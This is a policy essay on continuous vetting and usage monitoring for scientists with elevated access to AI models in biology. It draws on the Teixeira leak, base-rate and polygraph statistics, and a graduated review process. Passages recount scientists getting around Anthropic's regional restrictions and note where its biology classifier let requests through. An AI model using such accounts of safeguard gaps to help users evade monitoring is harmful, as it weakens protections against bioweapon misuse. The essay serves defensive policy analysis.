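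The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) confirms that Jack Teixeira's background check found some negative information. Adjudicators considered it alongside everything else and approved him for Top Secret access on June 29, 2021. The Inspector General thought the information justified monitoring him more closely, but his supervisors didn't know about it because agencies don't routinely share the details of background checks with a person's unit.

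The public doesn't know exactly what the check found. DCSA has refused to release the file, citing the Privacy Act, according to ClearanceJobs' *5 Reasons Jack Teixeira Was Able to Get a Security Clearance* (2023).

Teixeira was almost certainly in continuous vetting. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by October 2021, three months after his approval, though the Inspector General's summary doesn't mention his enrollment. At the time, the system scanned government and commercial records for signs of criminal or suspicious activity, according to the department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Nothing in the public accounts suggests he left any such record between his approval and his arrest.

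The FBI believes he began posting classified information as early as February 2022. His job maintaining classified computer systems let him open intelligence reports he had no work reason to read. His colleagues noticed this four times.

| Date | What colleagues saw | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret sites | Someone told his supervisor, but nobody wrote it down |
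| September 15, 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and copying something onto a Post-it note | They told him to shred the note, without checking what it said or whether he did, and wrote a memo |
| October 25, 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and answered others with what seemed to be Top Secret information | They ordered him to stop his "deep dives" and wrote another memo |
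| January 30, 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | They wrote a third memo and told security officials a much milder version |

The security officials never received the memos, so they didn't investigate further. The Inspector General concluded that three people in the unit understood their duty to report and deliberately failed to do it. Some members who knew more of the story feared that security officials might "overreact." Others wrongly thought that telling a supervisor was enough.

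The unit had also made his behavior harder to recognize as a problem. It encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. Some colleagues believed anyone with a clearance and a login could read whatever they found. An AI program could face the same confusion if a lab thinks approval for one project covers any question about any pathogen.

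The government discovered the leak only after a member of the chat group shared the material on other platforms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red flags missed on accused Pentagon leaker’s access to classified intelligence*. Investigators found the evidence easily once they knew where to look. Good Morning America reported that a government agency's access logs showed Teixeira apparently searching for a document in February 2023, the day before he posted it. FBI agents arrested him on April 13. The Air National Guard later took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty, according to CBS News.

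More frequent renewal would probably have failed too. A yearly check in June 2022 would have come after the first posts but before the first incident that anyone noticed. The next would have come two months after his arrest. Checks every six months would have included one in December 2022, when his supervisors knew about three incidents. But to learn about those incidents, the government would have had to ask the supervisors, who played down the problem to security officials a month later.

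### More data, or people who act on it

This case offers some support for more monitoring. Nobody monitored what staff printed, and night-shift technicians could spend hours alone in parts of a building full of classified information. The Air Force has an office that combines information on possible insider threats, including computer monitoring and reports from commanders. The Air Force Inspector General thought that proactively spotting unusual behavior and getting prompt reports from the unit would have let this office do its job.

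The other reading is that the government had enough information, but people did not pass it on. If any of the three who kept quiet had reported what they knew, officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and ended the leak several months sooner. Speaking more broadly, Donald Blersch, a former government security official, told Federal News Network that the challenge used to be getting information about people and is now knowing what to do with it all. He hopes AI will help find the connections, with trained people still making the decisions.

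The second interpretation seems stronger for the last eight or nine months of the leak, after colleagues had noticed something. For roughly the first five months, nobody in the unit had noticed anything, and only a record of what he was reading could have exposed him. So the case supports monitoring how people use their access, but gives almost no support to searching more criminal and financial databases.

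AI developers have records of what users ask, but someone has to review them. Developers also need a way for a postdoc to raise a concern without going through the head of the lab, and a mild first response, such as a phone call, because colleagues are more likely to speak up if they don't expect doing so to ruin a career.

### What could show deterrence

Supporters of continuous vetting can argue that its main benefit is deterrence, which is invisible. Teixeira's case gives mixed evidence for this. He reportedly worried about being caught copying out documents at work, but instead of stopping, he took the documents home and photographed them, which made the leak worse.

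Alert numbers are also inconclusive. Jones reports that they have been falling since the summer of 2025, which could mean that people are behaving better or reporting problems before the computer finds them, or that the searches have changed.

A fair test would need a comparison group. The government is still enrolling staff outside national security, and the Performance Accountability Council plans to offer continuous vetting for low-risk jobs by September 2027. The government could choose at random which offices join first and tell their staff that the checks have begun. A year later, it would search the same records for everyone, including those not yet enrolled. If it searched only the enrolled group, that group would look worse simply because someone had checked its records.

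To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

people, where p is the average rate of the behavior and d is the difference between the groups. If continuous vetting cut yearly arrests from 2% to 1.8%, the test would need about 75,000 people in each group, which the government could manage. If it halved leaks from one per 100,000 people a year, the test would need about 4.8 million in each group, more than everyone now enrolled. The government could therefore find out whether continuous vetting deters ordinary misconduct, but probably not whether it deters leaks. Random assignment by office would require somewhat larger groups, because people in the same office tend to behave alike.

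An AI developer could run a smaller test by telling a random half of its users that reviewers will read a sample of their conversations, then comparing the share of users in each half who stray from their declared projects. About 1,400 users in each half would be enough to detect a drop from 10% to 7%. Most of the users who strayed would be honest scientists whose interests had changed, so the result would be weak evidence of how the warning affects someone who wants to make a weapon.

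## Which signals should trigger a review of an AI user

A developer that tells users it may read their conversations still has to decide which events or patterns should trigger a review of a particular person's access. Some triggers, such as the end of a job, show almost conclusively that an approval is out of date. Others, such as an unexpected question about a virus, usually mean nothing. Nearly everyone who sets off a trigger will be innocent, so the developer's response matters as much as its choice of triggers.

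### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Who can see it | What it suggests | Innocent explanations | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of status: departure, ended project, lost laboratory approval | The user and the institution; the developer only if someone tells it or a university login stops working | The approval no longer fits the facts | A new job, an expired grant, late paperwork | Close, move or update the access |
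| Account security: unfamiliar login, shared account | The developer, sometimes the institution's IT staff | Somebody else is using the account | Travel, a new laptop, a labmate in a hurry | Ask for a fresh login, and lock the account if that fails |
| Use outside the declared purpose | The developer's software, then a reviewer or the institution | The project has changed, or the declaration was false | A new grant, teaching, reviewing a paper, curiosity | Ask the user, then the institution; restrict only the new topic meanwhile |
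| Report from a colleague | Colleagues and managers | A grievance, outside pressure or unexplained work | Rivalry, misunderstanding, illness | Check the facts before limiting access, unless the danger is urgent |
| Personal record: arrest, debt | Police, courts and lenders, sometimes the employer | Very little about misuse of AI | A mistaken arrest, a divorce, medical bills | Usually none |

Changes of status are the most useful triggers, because one phone call can confirm them and they rarely reflect badly on anyone. A lost laboratory approval needs a little more care, because the cause may be a serious accident or a late form. In either case, the developer can pause help with the work that needed the approval and leave the rest of the account unchanged.

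Account security triggers can often be wrong without doing much harm. If a developer asks 1,000 honest users to log in again for every stolen account it finds, and each login takes a minute, it wastes about 17 hours of scientists' time in total. Closing a stolen account that has relaxed safeguards seems worth that time. Account sharing is harder to handle because the second person may be a legitimate member of the lab who never applied for access. Offering that person their own account will often solve the problem.

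Use outside the declared purpose is the signal closest to what the developer worries about, but it can only be as precise as the declaration. OpenAI limits customers with trusted access to the research described in their approved application. Its list of possible approved uses includes computational biology and laboratory research support, and if an application were that broad, hardly any biology would fall outside it. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) contains one clearer rule that a reviewer can compare with a conversation. The approved uses of OpenAI's biodefense work exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning certain experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread.

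A single question often isn't enough to judge a user by. Anthropic explains in its privacy documentation that it keeps conversations for a time partly because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that under the company's new system for business customers, flags go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. The customer therefore has to find people who can tell a strange question from a dangerous one, like the administrators who receive flags in Anthropic's program for biologists.

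Colleagues can notice things that no software will, as they did four times with Jack Teixeira. OpenAI's terms for trusted access list anonymous reporting as an example of a channel customers should have. Anonymity helps a student who is worried about a supervisor, but it also makes it easy to report someone out of spite. A reviewer can therefore treat a report as a reason to check other evidence. If a student says that a scientist is secretly working on a dangerous virus, the scientist's use of the model may support the claim or make it look unlikely.

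Personal records are the weakest trigger. Suppose police arrest 1% of innocent users each year and 5% of malicious ones, which probably overstates how well arrests identify malicious users. In a program with 10,000 users, 2 of them malicious, police would arrest about 100 innocent users a year and an average of 0.1 malicious ones. Only about one arrest in 1,000 would involve a malicious user. Debt is probably no better, given that NSABB dismissed credit checks for scientists who handle pathogens. A developer should ignore most such records even if it could get them. The exceptions are arrests that bear directly on the access, such as those for stealing from a laboratory or threatening colleagues, and the employer will often know about those.

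### Official records and existing approvals

AI companies have little access to what governments know about their users. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. A company can ask a user for a passport, but it can't check a government's citizenship records whenever someone logs in.

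The records that matter for trustworthiness are even harder to get. As a private company, a developer can't search the FBI and terrorism databases, and it has no general access to the files behind a security clearance. The government also won't normally tell a company why it refused a scientist permission to work with a dangerous pathogen. The main exception is public sanctions lists, which a developer can search every day for almost nothing.

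The developer could instead rely on an existing government approval, such as select agent approval. This is useful evidence when a scientist first applies for access, and it saves the developer from repeating the government's work. But the FBI check behind it doesn't assess character, and the developer can't learn from it what the scientist wants from a model.

It would also work poorly as a requirement for all users. A biologist who designs proteins on a computer has no reason to apply for it, and one who works abroad is outside the system. Security clearances involve a broader check, but most academic biologists don't have one. A clearance also doesn't rule out misuse, since Jack Teixeira held one when he leaked classified documents.

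The end of a government approval is a reasonable trigger for review, as long as the developer doesn't assume the user was barred. About 2,000 select agent approvals seem to end each year, while the FBI identified only 18 barred people in 2024, some of them probably first-time applicants. So fewer than 1 in 100 of these approvals would end because of a legal bar. Most of the others presumably end because someone moved or finished a project.

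A government could help without sharing its files. With the scientist's consent, the developer would submit a name, and the agency would say only whether a particular approval was still valid. The developer wouldn't learn about arrests or illnesses, and if the answer was no, it would ask the institution what had changed. Such a service doesn't seem far-fetched, since Anthropic has already enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government.

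### Scientists whose purpose Anthropic could not determine

The best public evidence on how these triggers work comes from cases involving people without elevated access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Two involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one was a grant application about another family of viruses, and two concerned toxins. In all five, people had got around Anthropic's restrictions on where its models are available.

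Volz wrote in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company had disrupted several "potential plots". Anthropic's own, more cautious account describes the people as working scientists, withholds their names and countries, and adds, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Anthropic could not tell whether the research was for medicine or weapons, because the same work could serve either.

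In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The topic alone was worrying, but investigators looked further partly because the application presented the researchers as civilians and placed the work at a military institute. Either detail would have meant less by itself, since military institutes do plenty of harmless medical research and civilian virologists study dangerous viruses for good reasons. The investigators found that the request had come through a service with dozens of life scientists as users.

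The second scientist seemed to belong to a credible institution and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work on its weakest models, and the company judged that the models had mainly given clerical help with planning and data analysis. The plan was still alarming because it involved a virus that could cause a pandemic. A reviewer would have judged the case very differently depending on whether they looked only at the institution or only at the plan.

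The biology classifier stopped much less in the other three cases. It let the grant application through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. It also let most of the toxin research through because it is designed to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. One toxin project had an explicit medical goal. In the other, the researcher told Claude to keep progress reports vague about what the team was studying. That looks suspicious, though scientists also hide details of unpublished work from competitors.

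Anthropic banned the accounts. In both toxin cases, it cited a breach of its regional rules, which it could establish without knowing anyone's intent. The bans did not necessarily stop the research. In the first case, the service's operator regained access within days, and the virus project continued.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. A developer that reviewed people simply because of where they worked would therefore waste much of its effort and treat many of them unfairly.

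These cases support checking accounts and institutions. Anthropic agrees, arguing that developers can't safely provide help with this kind of biology without such signals and some retained data. The cases provide much less evidence about approved scientists who later become dangerous, because a verification program would probably have turned all five away at the start. They were using Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

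They also show that even a thorough review can establish little about intent. Anthropic's investigators had conversations, account details and knowledge of the institutions, but they still couldn't say what the research was for. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary published the same day, Gounder (2026) points out that the company acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist. Anthropic therefore had to choose its own threshold for intervening. A developer can make that choice fairer by basing decisions on things it can prove, such as a false affiliation or an unapproved project.

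### Why most flagged users are innocent

Even a very accurate test gives mostly false alarms when the people it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose that 2 of a program's 10,000 users are malicious. This share, called the base rate, is 0.02%. Once a year, the developer runs a test that catches 90% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones.

The test flags 1.8 of the 2 malicious users on average. It also flags 1% of the other 9,998, or about 100 innocent people. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of malicious users the test catches and f the share of innocent users it flags, then

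share of flagged users who are malicious = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here the share of flagged users who are malicious is 1.8/101.8, or about 1.8% (one in 57), even though most people would call a test with these error rates excellent.

Nobody knows how many users are malicious, and two in 10,000 may be an overestimate. If the rate were one in 100,000, the same test would flag about 1,100 innocent users for each malicious one it caught. Even at two in 10,000, the test would have to flag only about 2 of the 9,998 innocent users, while still catching 90% of the malicious ones, for a flagged user to be as likely malicious as innocent.

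Testing more often adds false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 1% of innocent users each month, and each month's result is independent of the last, the chance that it flags a given innocent user at least once in a year is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%

That is about 1,140 people instead of 100. In return, the developer almost certainly catches both malicious users, rather than an average of 1.8, and catches them sooner. To keep the share of innocent users flagged in a year at 1%, each monthly test could flag only about 1 in 1,200 of them.

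The monthly results probably wouldn't be independent. A test that flags a scientist in January because she studies plague will probably flag her again in February. In the extreme case, the same 100 people would receive all of a year's 1,200 false flags, and they would mostly be scientists with the most sensitive legitimate projects. A malicious user who passed in January would also tend to keep passing, so the developer would gain less from the extra tests than the calculation suggests.

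Developers can reduce false alarms by improving the test. Anthropic reported that its latest biology safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine than the safeguards it launched with Fable 5. If a developer could cut the example's 1% false-alarm rate by the same proportion, the yearly test would flag 15 innocent people, and about one in nine flagged users would be malicious. However, Anthropic reported this improvement for elementary questions, and approved scientists routinely ask much harder ones.

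### The polygraph calculation

The US government faced the same statistical problem with lie detectors. A polygraph measures bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to infer whether the person is lying. In March 1999, after a suspected espionage case, the Department of Energy began developing a polygraph screening program for an estimated 800 employees. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003) reports that Congress expanded the program to 13,000 employees that October and widened it again the following year.

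The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates what would happen if the government tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. The council assumed a test more accurate than it believed polygraphs to be. A low threshold for failing someone would catch most of the spies but also fail many loyal employees, while a high threshold would fail few people of either kind.

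| Test of 10,000 people | Guilty people caught | Guilty people missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per guilty person caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed yearly test of AI users | 1.8 | 0.2 | 100 | 56 |
| Polygraph with a sensitive threshold | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 200 |
| Polygraph with a strict threshold | 2 | 8 | 39 | 20 |

The strict threshold seems fairer and classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass the test and keep working. The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for the government to rely on in screening employees. It also noted that the sensitive threshold might lead managers to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal people.

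The assumed test of AI users does better than the sensitive polygraph only because the assumptions are generous. A test with that polygraph's error rates, applied to a program with 2 malicious users, would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each malicious one it caught. No developer has published figures showing that it can identify malicious scientists among approved ones with close to 90% accuracy, and that accuracy would be very hard to measure with so few cases.

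All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate polygraph accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examiner could ask about a definite event. Examiners ask vaguer questions in screening, so accuracy there is almost certainly lower. A classifier that works well on dangerous prompts written by testers could likewise do worse with a real insider, whose questions may look like ordinary research.

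The National Research Council thought polygraphs might deter some people and persuade others to confess, but it worried that agencies using them would relax their other precautions. Others have raised the same concern about honesty tests for job applicants. An AI developer runs the same risk if it treats unflagged users as safe.

### Why a flag should only start a review

Supporters of monitoring can accept all of this arithmetic and still defend flags, because a flag can lead to a ten-minute review rather than a loss of access. A hundred such reviews a year is a small amount of work for a chance to stop a biological attack. The National Research Council similarly advised that if agencies used polygraphs at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never directly to action against the employee.

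A second piece of evidence can change the odds a lot. Suppose the developer gives the 102 flagged users another test with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It would flag about 1 of the 100 innocent users and 1.6 of the 1.8 malicious ones. A user flagged by both tests would have a 62% chance of being malicious, compared with 1.8% after the first test.

The difficulty is finding that second test. Doctors can screen healthy people with an imperfect test because they often have a more accurate one for those who test positive. The National Research Council pointed out that no such follow-up existed for the polygraph. AI developers have one for some triggers. An employer can confirm that someone has left, a fresh login can confirm who is using an account, and a biosafety office can confirm a project. But developers have no comparable way to confirm that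 a scientist means well, as Anthropic's five cases showed.

A graduated review starts with the cheapest and least intrusive check and goes further only if doubts remain:

1. Software checks whether the account is secure and whether the declared project covers the activity.
2. A reviewer reads the flagged conversations and dismisses obvious mistakes.
3. The reviewer asks the user for an explanation. The user keeps access for the approved project.
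4. The reviewer asks the institution to confirm the explanation, using contact details already on file.
5. A specialist decides whether to keep, limit or withdraw the access and gives reasons. Somebody else hears any appeal.

For some triggers, the developer should skip the milder responses. It should lock a stolen account immediately, and if a user openly asks for help with a weapon, it should suspend them before asking for an explanation. OpenAI's terms for trusted access already allow most of these responses, mild and severe, but don't commit the company to trying the milder ones first. A scientist might reasonably want that commitment in writing.

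Starting with a brief check also saves a lot of work. Suppose the monthly test produces 1,200 false flags a year. If the first look takes 10 minutes per flag and clears 80% of them, 240 remain. If asking users and institutions about each remaining flag takes 2 hours and clears 90% of those, 24 reach a specialist, who spends 20 hours on each. The total is 1,160 hours, or about two-thirds of one person's working year. Giving every flag the full 20 hours would take 24,000 hours, or about 14 people's full-time work for a year.

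The main risk is that reviewers stop paying attention, as they can with renewal forms. A developer can test for this by having its staff create a few realistic suspicious cases and checking whether reviewers escalate them.

A stricter critic could say that graduated review is too gentle when the possible harm is so large. Suppose a two-month suspension costs an innocent scientist $10,000 in lost work. Suspending everyone the yearly test flags would cost innocent users about $1 million and stop 1.8 malicious ones. That would be worth the cost if each malicious user would otherwise do more than about $560,000 of harm on average, and a biological attack could do far more.

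This is a serious objection, and its force depends on how well the follow-up works. If it identifies nearly all the malicious users within a few days, the developer gets most of the benefit of mass suspension with far less disruption. If it identifies only half, the other half could easily do more harm than mass suspension would have done. But mass suspension isn't reliable either, because it comes too late for a user who already has what they wanted and misses everyone the test didn't flag. That is another reason to withhold the most dangerous answers even from approved scientists. Flags and reviews are better suited to the large amount of biology that is less dangerous.

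### One virologist, from flag to decision

Suppose a virologist's lab has approval to use a model to engineer a harmless virus that delivers gene therapy. Over three weeks, a growing share of the virologist's questions concerns a dangerous relative of that virus, and the monitoring software flags the change.

The software first checks the account. Dr. Hale has logged in from her usual laptop with her hardware key, so theft is unlikely. It then compares her questions with her declaration, which doesn't mention the dangerous virus. Based on the example's yearly test, the chance that she is malicious is now about 1 in 57. She may instead have a new grant or be preparing a lecture.

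On Tuesday a reviewer reads Dr. Hale's flagged conversations but not the rest of her account. The questions are coherent and look like the start of a research project. The reviewer writes to her, describes the mismatch and asks whether her work has changed. Her gene therapy questions still get full answers, while the ordinary safeguards apply again to questions about the dangerous virus.

Dr. Hale replies the next day, slightly annoyed. Her lab has won a grant to study how the dangerous virus enters cells, and she forgot to update the declaration. A malicious scientist could give the same explanation, so the reviewer thanks her and checks with her university's biosafety office, using the number the developer has had since the lab applied.

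The office's answer can be useful evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Suppose the office would confirm the project for 95% of innocent users in this position and for 20% of malicious ones, since a malicious insider may have a real grant. A confirmation would lower the chance that Dr. Hale is malicious from 1 in 57 to about 1 in 265. If the office had never heard of the project, the chance would rise to about 22%. That would justify suspending her access during an investigation, but she would still probably be innocent. The office's records might be out of date, for example.

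On Friday the office confirms the grant. It adds that the biosafety committee has approved only computer analysis so far and will consider laboratory work next month. Several of Dr. Hale's questions were about laboratory work. She may be planning ahead, as applicants to a committee have to, but the developer has no approval to rely on for laboratory work.

The following Monday, a specialist decides that Dr. Hale can keep her access. The developer adds the computer analysis to her declared project, but questions about laboratory work with the dangerous virus stay under the ordinary safeguards until the committee approves that work. The developer sends her the reasons for the decision and explains how to appeal. It records the outcome as a change of project so that the next reviewer won't mistake an old flag for evidence of misconduct.

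## What continuous evaluation costs researchers in privacy

Dr. Hale kept her access, but a reviewer at an AI company read her questions about an unpublished project, and her university's biosafety office learned that something about her had looked odd. She had only forgotten to update a form. Since nearly everyone whom monitoring flags is innocent, most of the privacy lost to it will be that of people like her.

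That cost depends largely on whether the developer watches a scientist's whole life or only the scientist's work with the model.

### A scientist's life and a scientist's prompts

The government's record searches mostly cover events outside work, which often involve other people, while usage monitoring covers only the scientist's exchanges with a model.

| | Monitoring a person's life | Monitoring work with a model |
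|---|---|---|
| What the monitor collects | Arrests, debts, travel, sometimes health and family contacts | Prompts, answers, uploaded files, login details |
| Who sees it | Background-check firms, investigators, sometimes the employer | Software, then the developer's reviewers or the institution's staff |
| How long it lasts | Often many years | Usually 30 days, but longer after a flag |
| Harm from an error | Somebody else's arrest appears on the scientist's record | A reviewer mistakes vaccine research for weapons research |
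| Harm from a leak | Blackmail, identity theft, embarrassment for relatives | A rival learns about an unpublished idea |
| Harm from reuse | An employer holds an old debt or illness against the scientist | An employer uses the logs to judge performance |

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. Some of the files dated from 2000. About 1.8 million of those people had never applied for a clearance or a job, and most of them were applicants' spouses or partners. An AI developer has little reason to collect records like these, because arrests and debts only weakly predict misuse of a model.

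Developers usually delete logs of a scientist's work much sooner, but they may keep them longer after a false alarm. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. So a scientist whose harmless question looks suspicious loses privacy even if the reviewer clears her in ten minutes. With the monthly test that produced 1,200 false flags a year in a program with 10,000 users, a developer that deleted each flagged conversation after 30 days would hold about 100 of them at any time, compared with 2,400 if it kept them all for two years.

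A developer could avoid most of this by deleting a conversation soon after a reviewer clears it and keeping only a note of the outcome.

### Unpublished ideas, patient data and trade secrets

For an academic, the most valuable thing in the logs is probably a research idea. A virologist may spend two years on a hypothesis that a competitor could test in two months. Reviewers need to understand biology to review biology conversations well, so they could also recognize a good idea and use it. AI companies also do biological research. A developer should therefore require its reviewers to keep what they read confidential and bar them from working on research that overlaps with it.

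Confidentiality also matters for patents. In Europe, an inventor who publicly discloses an invention before applying for a patent usually loses the right to one. Showing it to someone who has a duty to keep it secret doesn't normally count as public disclosure, so a scientist needs to know that the reviewer has that duty.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, the access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. This protects well against casual snooping. But a reviewer can still remember an idea after reading it, and the log helps an individual scientist only if someone tells her that a reviewer has read her work.

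Patient data is different because patients haven't agreed to the monitoring and usually don't know about it. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital needs a signed agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient information for it. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer such agreements, but a scientist can easily use a product or feature that isn't covered. Anthropic's HIPAA terms don't cover its coding assistant, Claude Code, or the tool that lets a model run code on the company's servers, and they generally exclude beta features. The system blocks many of these features for organizations covered by the terms, but not all.

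A signed agreement doesn't stop people from reading patient data either. OpenAI may switch a customer to what it calls Safety Retention if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, but it must notify the customer in writing. It may then keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them. Customers with a health agreement can still use eligible parts of the service for patient data under Safety Retention. The simplest protection is to remove patients' identities first. This works well for a table of blood pressures but badly for a whole genome, which can identify a patient without a name.

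A drug company mainly worries about trade secrets. US law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, so the company needs contracts that restrict who can read its prompts. It also has more bargaining power than a graduate student. If it objects strongly enough to an AI developer's terms, the developer may change them, as Anthropic did when it built a new monitoring system for businesses.

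### How scientists react to scrutiny

Scrutiny could harm research even if nobody misuses the data, because scientists may leave the field or avoid topics that attract attention. The evidence mostly concerns government rules rather than AI monitoring.

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules for research on dangerous pathogens. In 2010, Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues published an analysis of how the publication of anthrax and Ebola papers had changed. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and 3 afterwards. For Ebola, Moseman's *Study* gives a fall from 14 to 6.

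Rapid growth in funding could explain part of this apparently huge loss. If funding for a field increases tenfold and the number of papers doubles, papers per dollar fall by 80% even without extra paperwork. New money also pays for laboratories and vaccines. The analysis compared the pathogen researchers with a control group who studied *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium outside the new rules. This comparison helped interpret the change in turnover, which rose only among the pathogen researchers. But it can't fully separate the effect of the rules from the effect of a spending boom that the control group didn't share.

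The field grew overall, with more organizations taking part and more papers published. So the rules didn't drive scientists away in general, although more generous funding may have attracted as many as the rules deterred. The scientists Casman interviewed complained mainly about paperwork that had little to do with privacy, such as recording precise volumes when they moved samples between containers.

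One example from Grant's article does concern checks on people. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, said it took about a month in 1998 to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory. By 2010, with background checks and psychological and medical tests, new staff waited six to nine months to enter the less secure laboratory where they trained. An AI developer that copied those checks could easily delay a postdoc for a quarter of a two-year contract, while monitoring usage alone would cause almost no delay.

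Rules like these are also hard to remove. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on the pathogen rules, notes that the government has changed the list of Tier 1 agents only twice, each time to add an agent, and has published no criteria for removing one. AI developers should decide in advance what evidence would let them stop monitoring a topic.

Better evidence on fear comes from scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to investigations of university researchers. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) cites Feng Franklin Tao and Gang Chen as examples of scientists who were falsely accused and spent years clearing their names.

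Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 45% of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. The researchers also tracked scientists who moved abroad, using the affiliations on published papers. According to *Reverse Brain Drain*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the work, departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began. More than 1,000 life scientists left in 2021.

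The sample wasn't random, and frightened people may have been more likely to respond, so 42% could be too high for the whole population. Departures were already increasing before 2018, and China was offering scientists more money and prestige. Prosecution is far more frightening than losing an AI account. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate how many biologists would avoid an AI model because a company monitors its use.

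Among the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms, and 65% worried that collaborating with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. Scientists with elevated access also have to fill in forms and declare their projects. If an honest omission can end someone's access, careful people will worry, and those whose nationality already attracts suspicion will probably worry most. A developer can reduce this fear by letting users correct a declaration without penalty.

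Surveillance can also discourage people who are doing nothing illegal. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell by roughly 20–30% after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. This is decent evidence that people avoid even legal reading when they think the government is watching. But Penney studied the general public, who could skip an article on car bombs without losing much. A virologist who needs an answer for her experiment will be more reluctant to skip the question, though she may ask an open-weight model instead.

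Nobody seems to have published a survey of how biologists with elevated access respond to monitoring, which is unsurprising because the formal programs only began in 2026. A developer could pay a university to survey the developer's users anonymously, asking whether they had avoided any legitimate question in the past month and where they had asked it instead. If many had gone elsewhere, the developer would be losing useful information through monitoring as well as annoying its users.

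### NASA v. Nelson

The best-known US case about background checks on scientists concerned the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which NASA owns and the California Institute of Technology runs. Proskauer's *NASA v. Nelson, 562 U.S. ___, 131 S. Ct. 746 (2011)* (2011) explains that 28 contract employees there had never had a government background investigation. In 2004, on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, the president ordered uniform identification standards for federal workers, including contractors. The laboratory told its staff that anyone who didn't complete the new background check would lose access to the site and face dismissal.

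The employees sued. According to Midpage's *National Aeronautics & Space Administration v. Nelson*, they objected to questions about illegal drug use that also required them to disclose treatment or counseling, and to a form that asked other people open-ended questions about their suitability. The second objection seems reasonable, since a former landlord could answer an open-ended question with gossip.

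An appeals court blocked parts of the check, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in January 2011, with Justice Elena Kagan taking no part (SCOTUSblog's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson*). The Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects a right to keep personal information private, and held that these questions wouldn't violate it.

Bricker's *NASA v Nelson* quotes Justice Samuel Alito's two reasons: the government has an interest as an employer in managing its own operations, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies can do with the answers. According to *NASA v. Nelson*, a summary by the privacy group EPIC, the Court also considered the fear of a data breach but thought the mere possibility of a leak wasn't enough to make the questions unlawful. Four years after the ruling, the theft of 21.5 million people's background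 records came to light.

The Court's ruling that the government can ask scientists about drug counseling relied partly on the Privacy Act, which binds federal agencies and generally doesn't cover a company handling its own customers' data. The Constitution also mostly restrains the government, so an AI developer needs no constitutional justification for its questions. But a scientist who answers them lacks one of the protections that persuaded the Court. The developer has to replace that protection in its contract by limiting who sees the answers and what they can use them for.

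The legal position could change if the government told a developer whom to investigate and how. Courts sometimes apply constitutional limits to a company that acts on the government's behalf.

### US and EU rules for companies

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a company buys a background report from a business that compiles them. The buyer needs a legally permitted purpose and must notify the person if it acts against them because of the report. An employer must also get written permission before buying the report and show it to the person before acting against them. An AI developer isn't the scientist's employer, so these extra duties may not apply, but it could easily follow them anyway. This would give the scientist a chance to correct errors, such as an arrest record that belongs to someone else with the same name.

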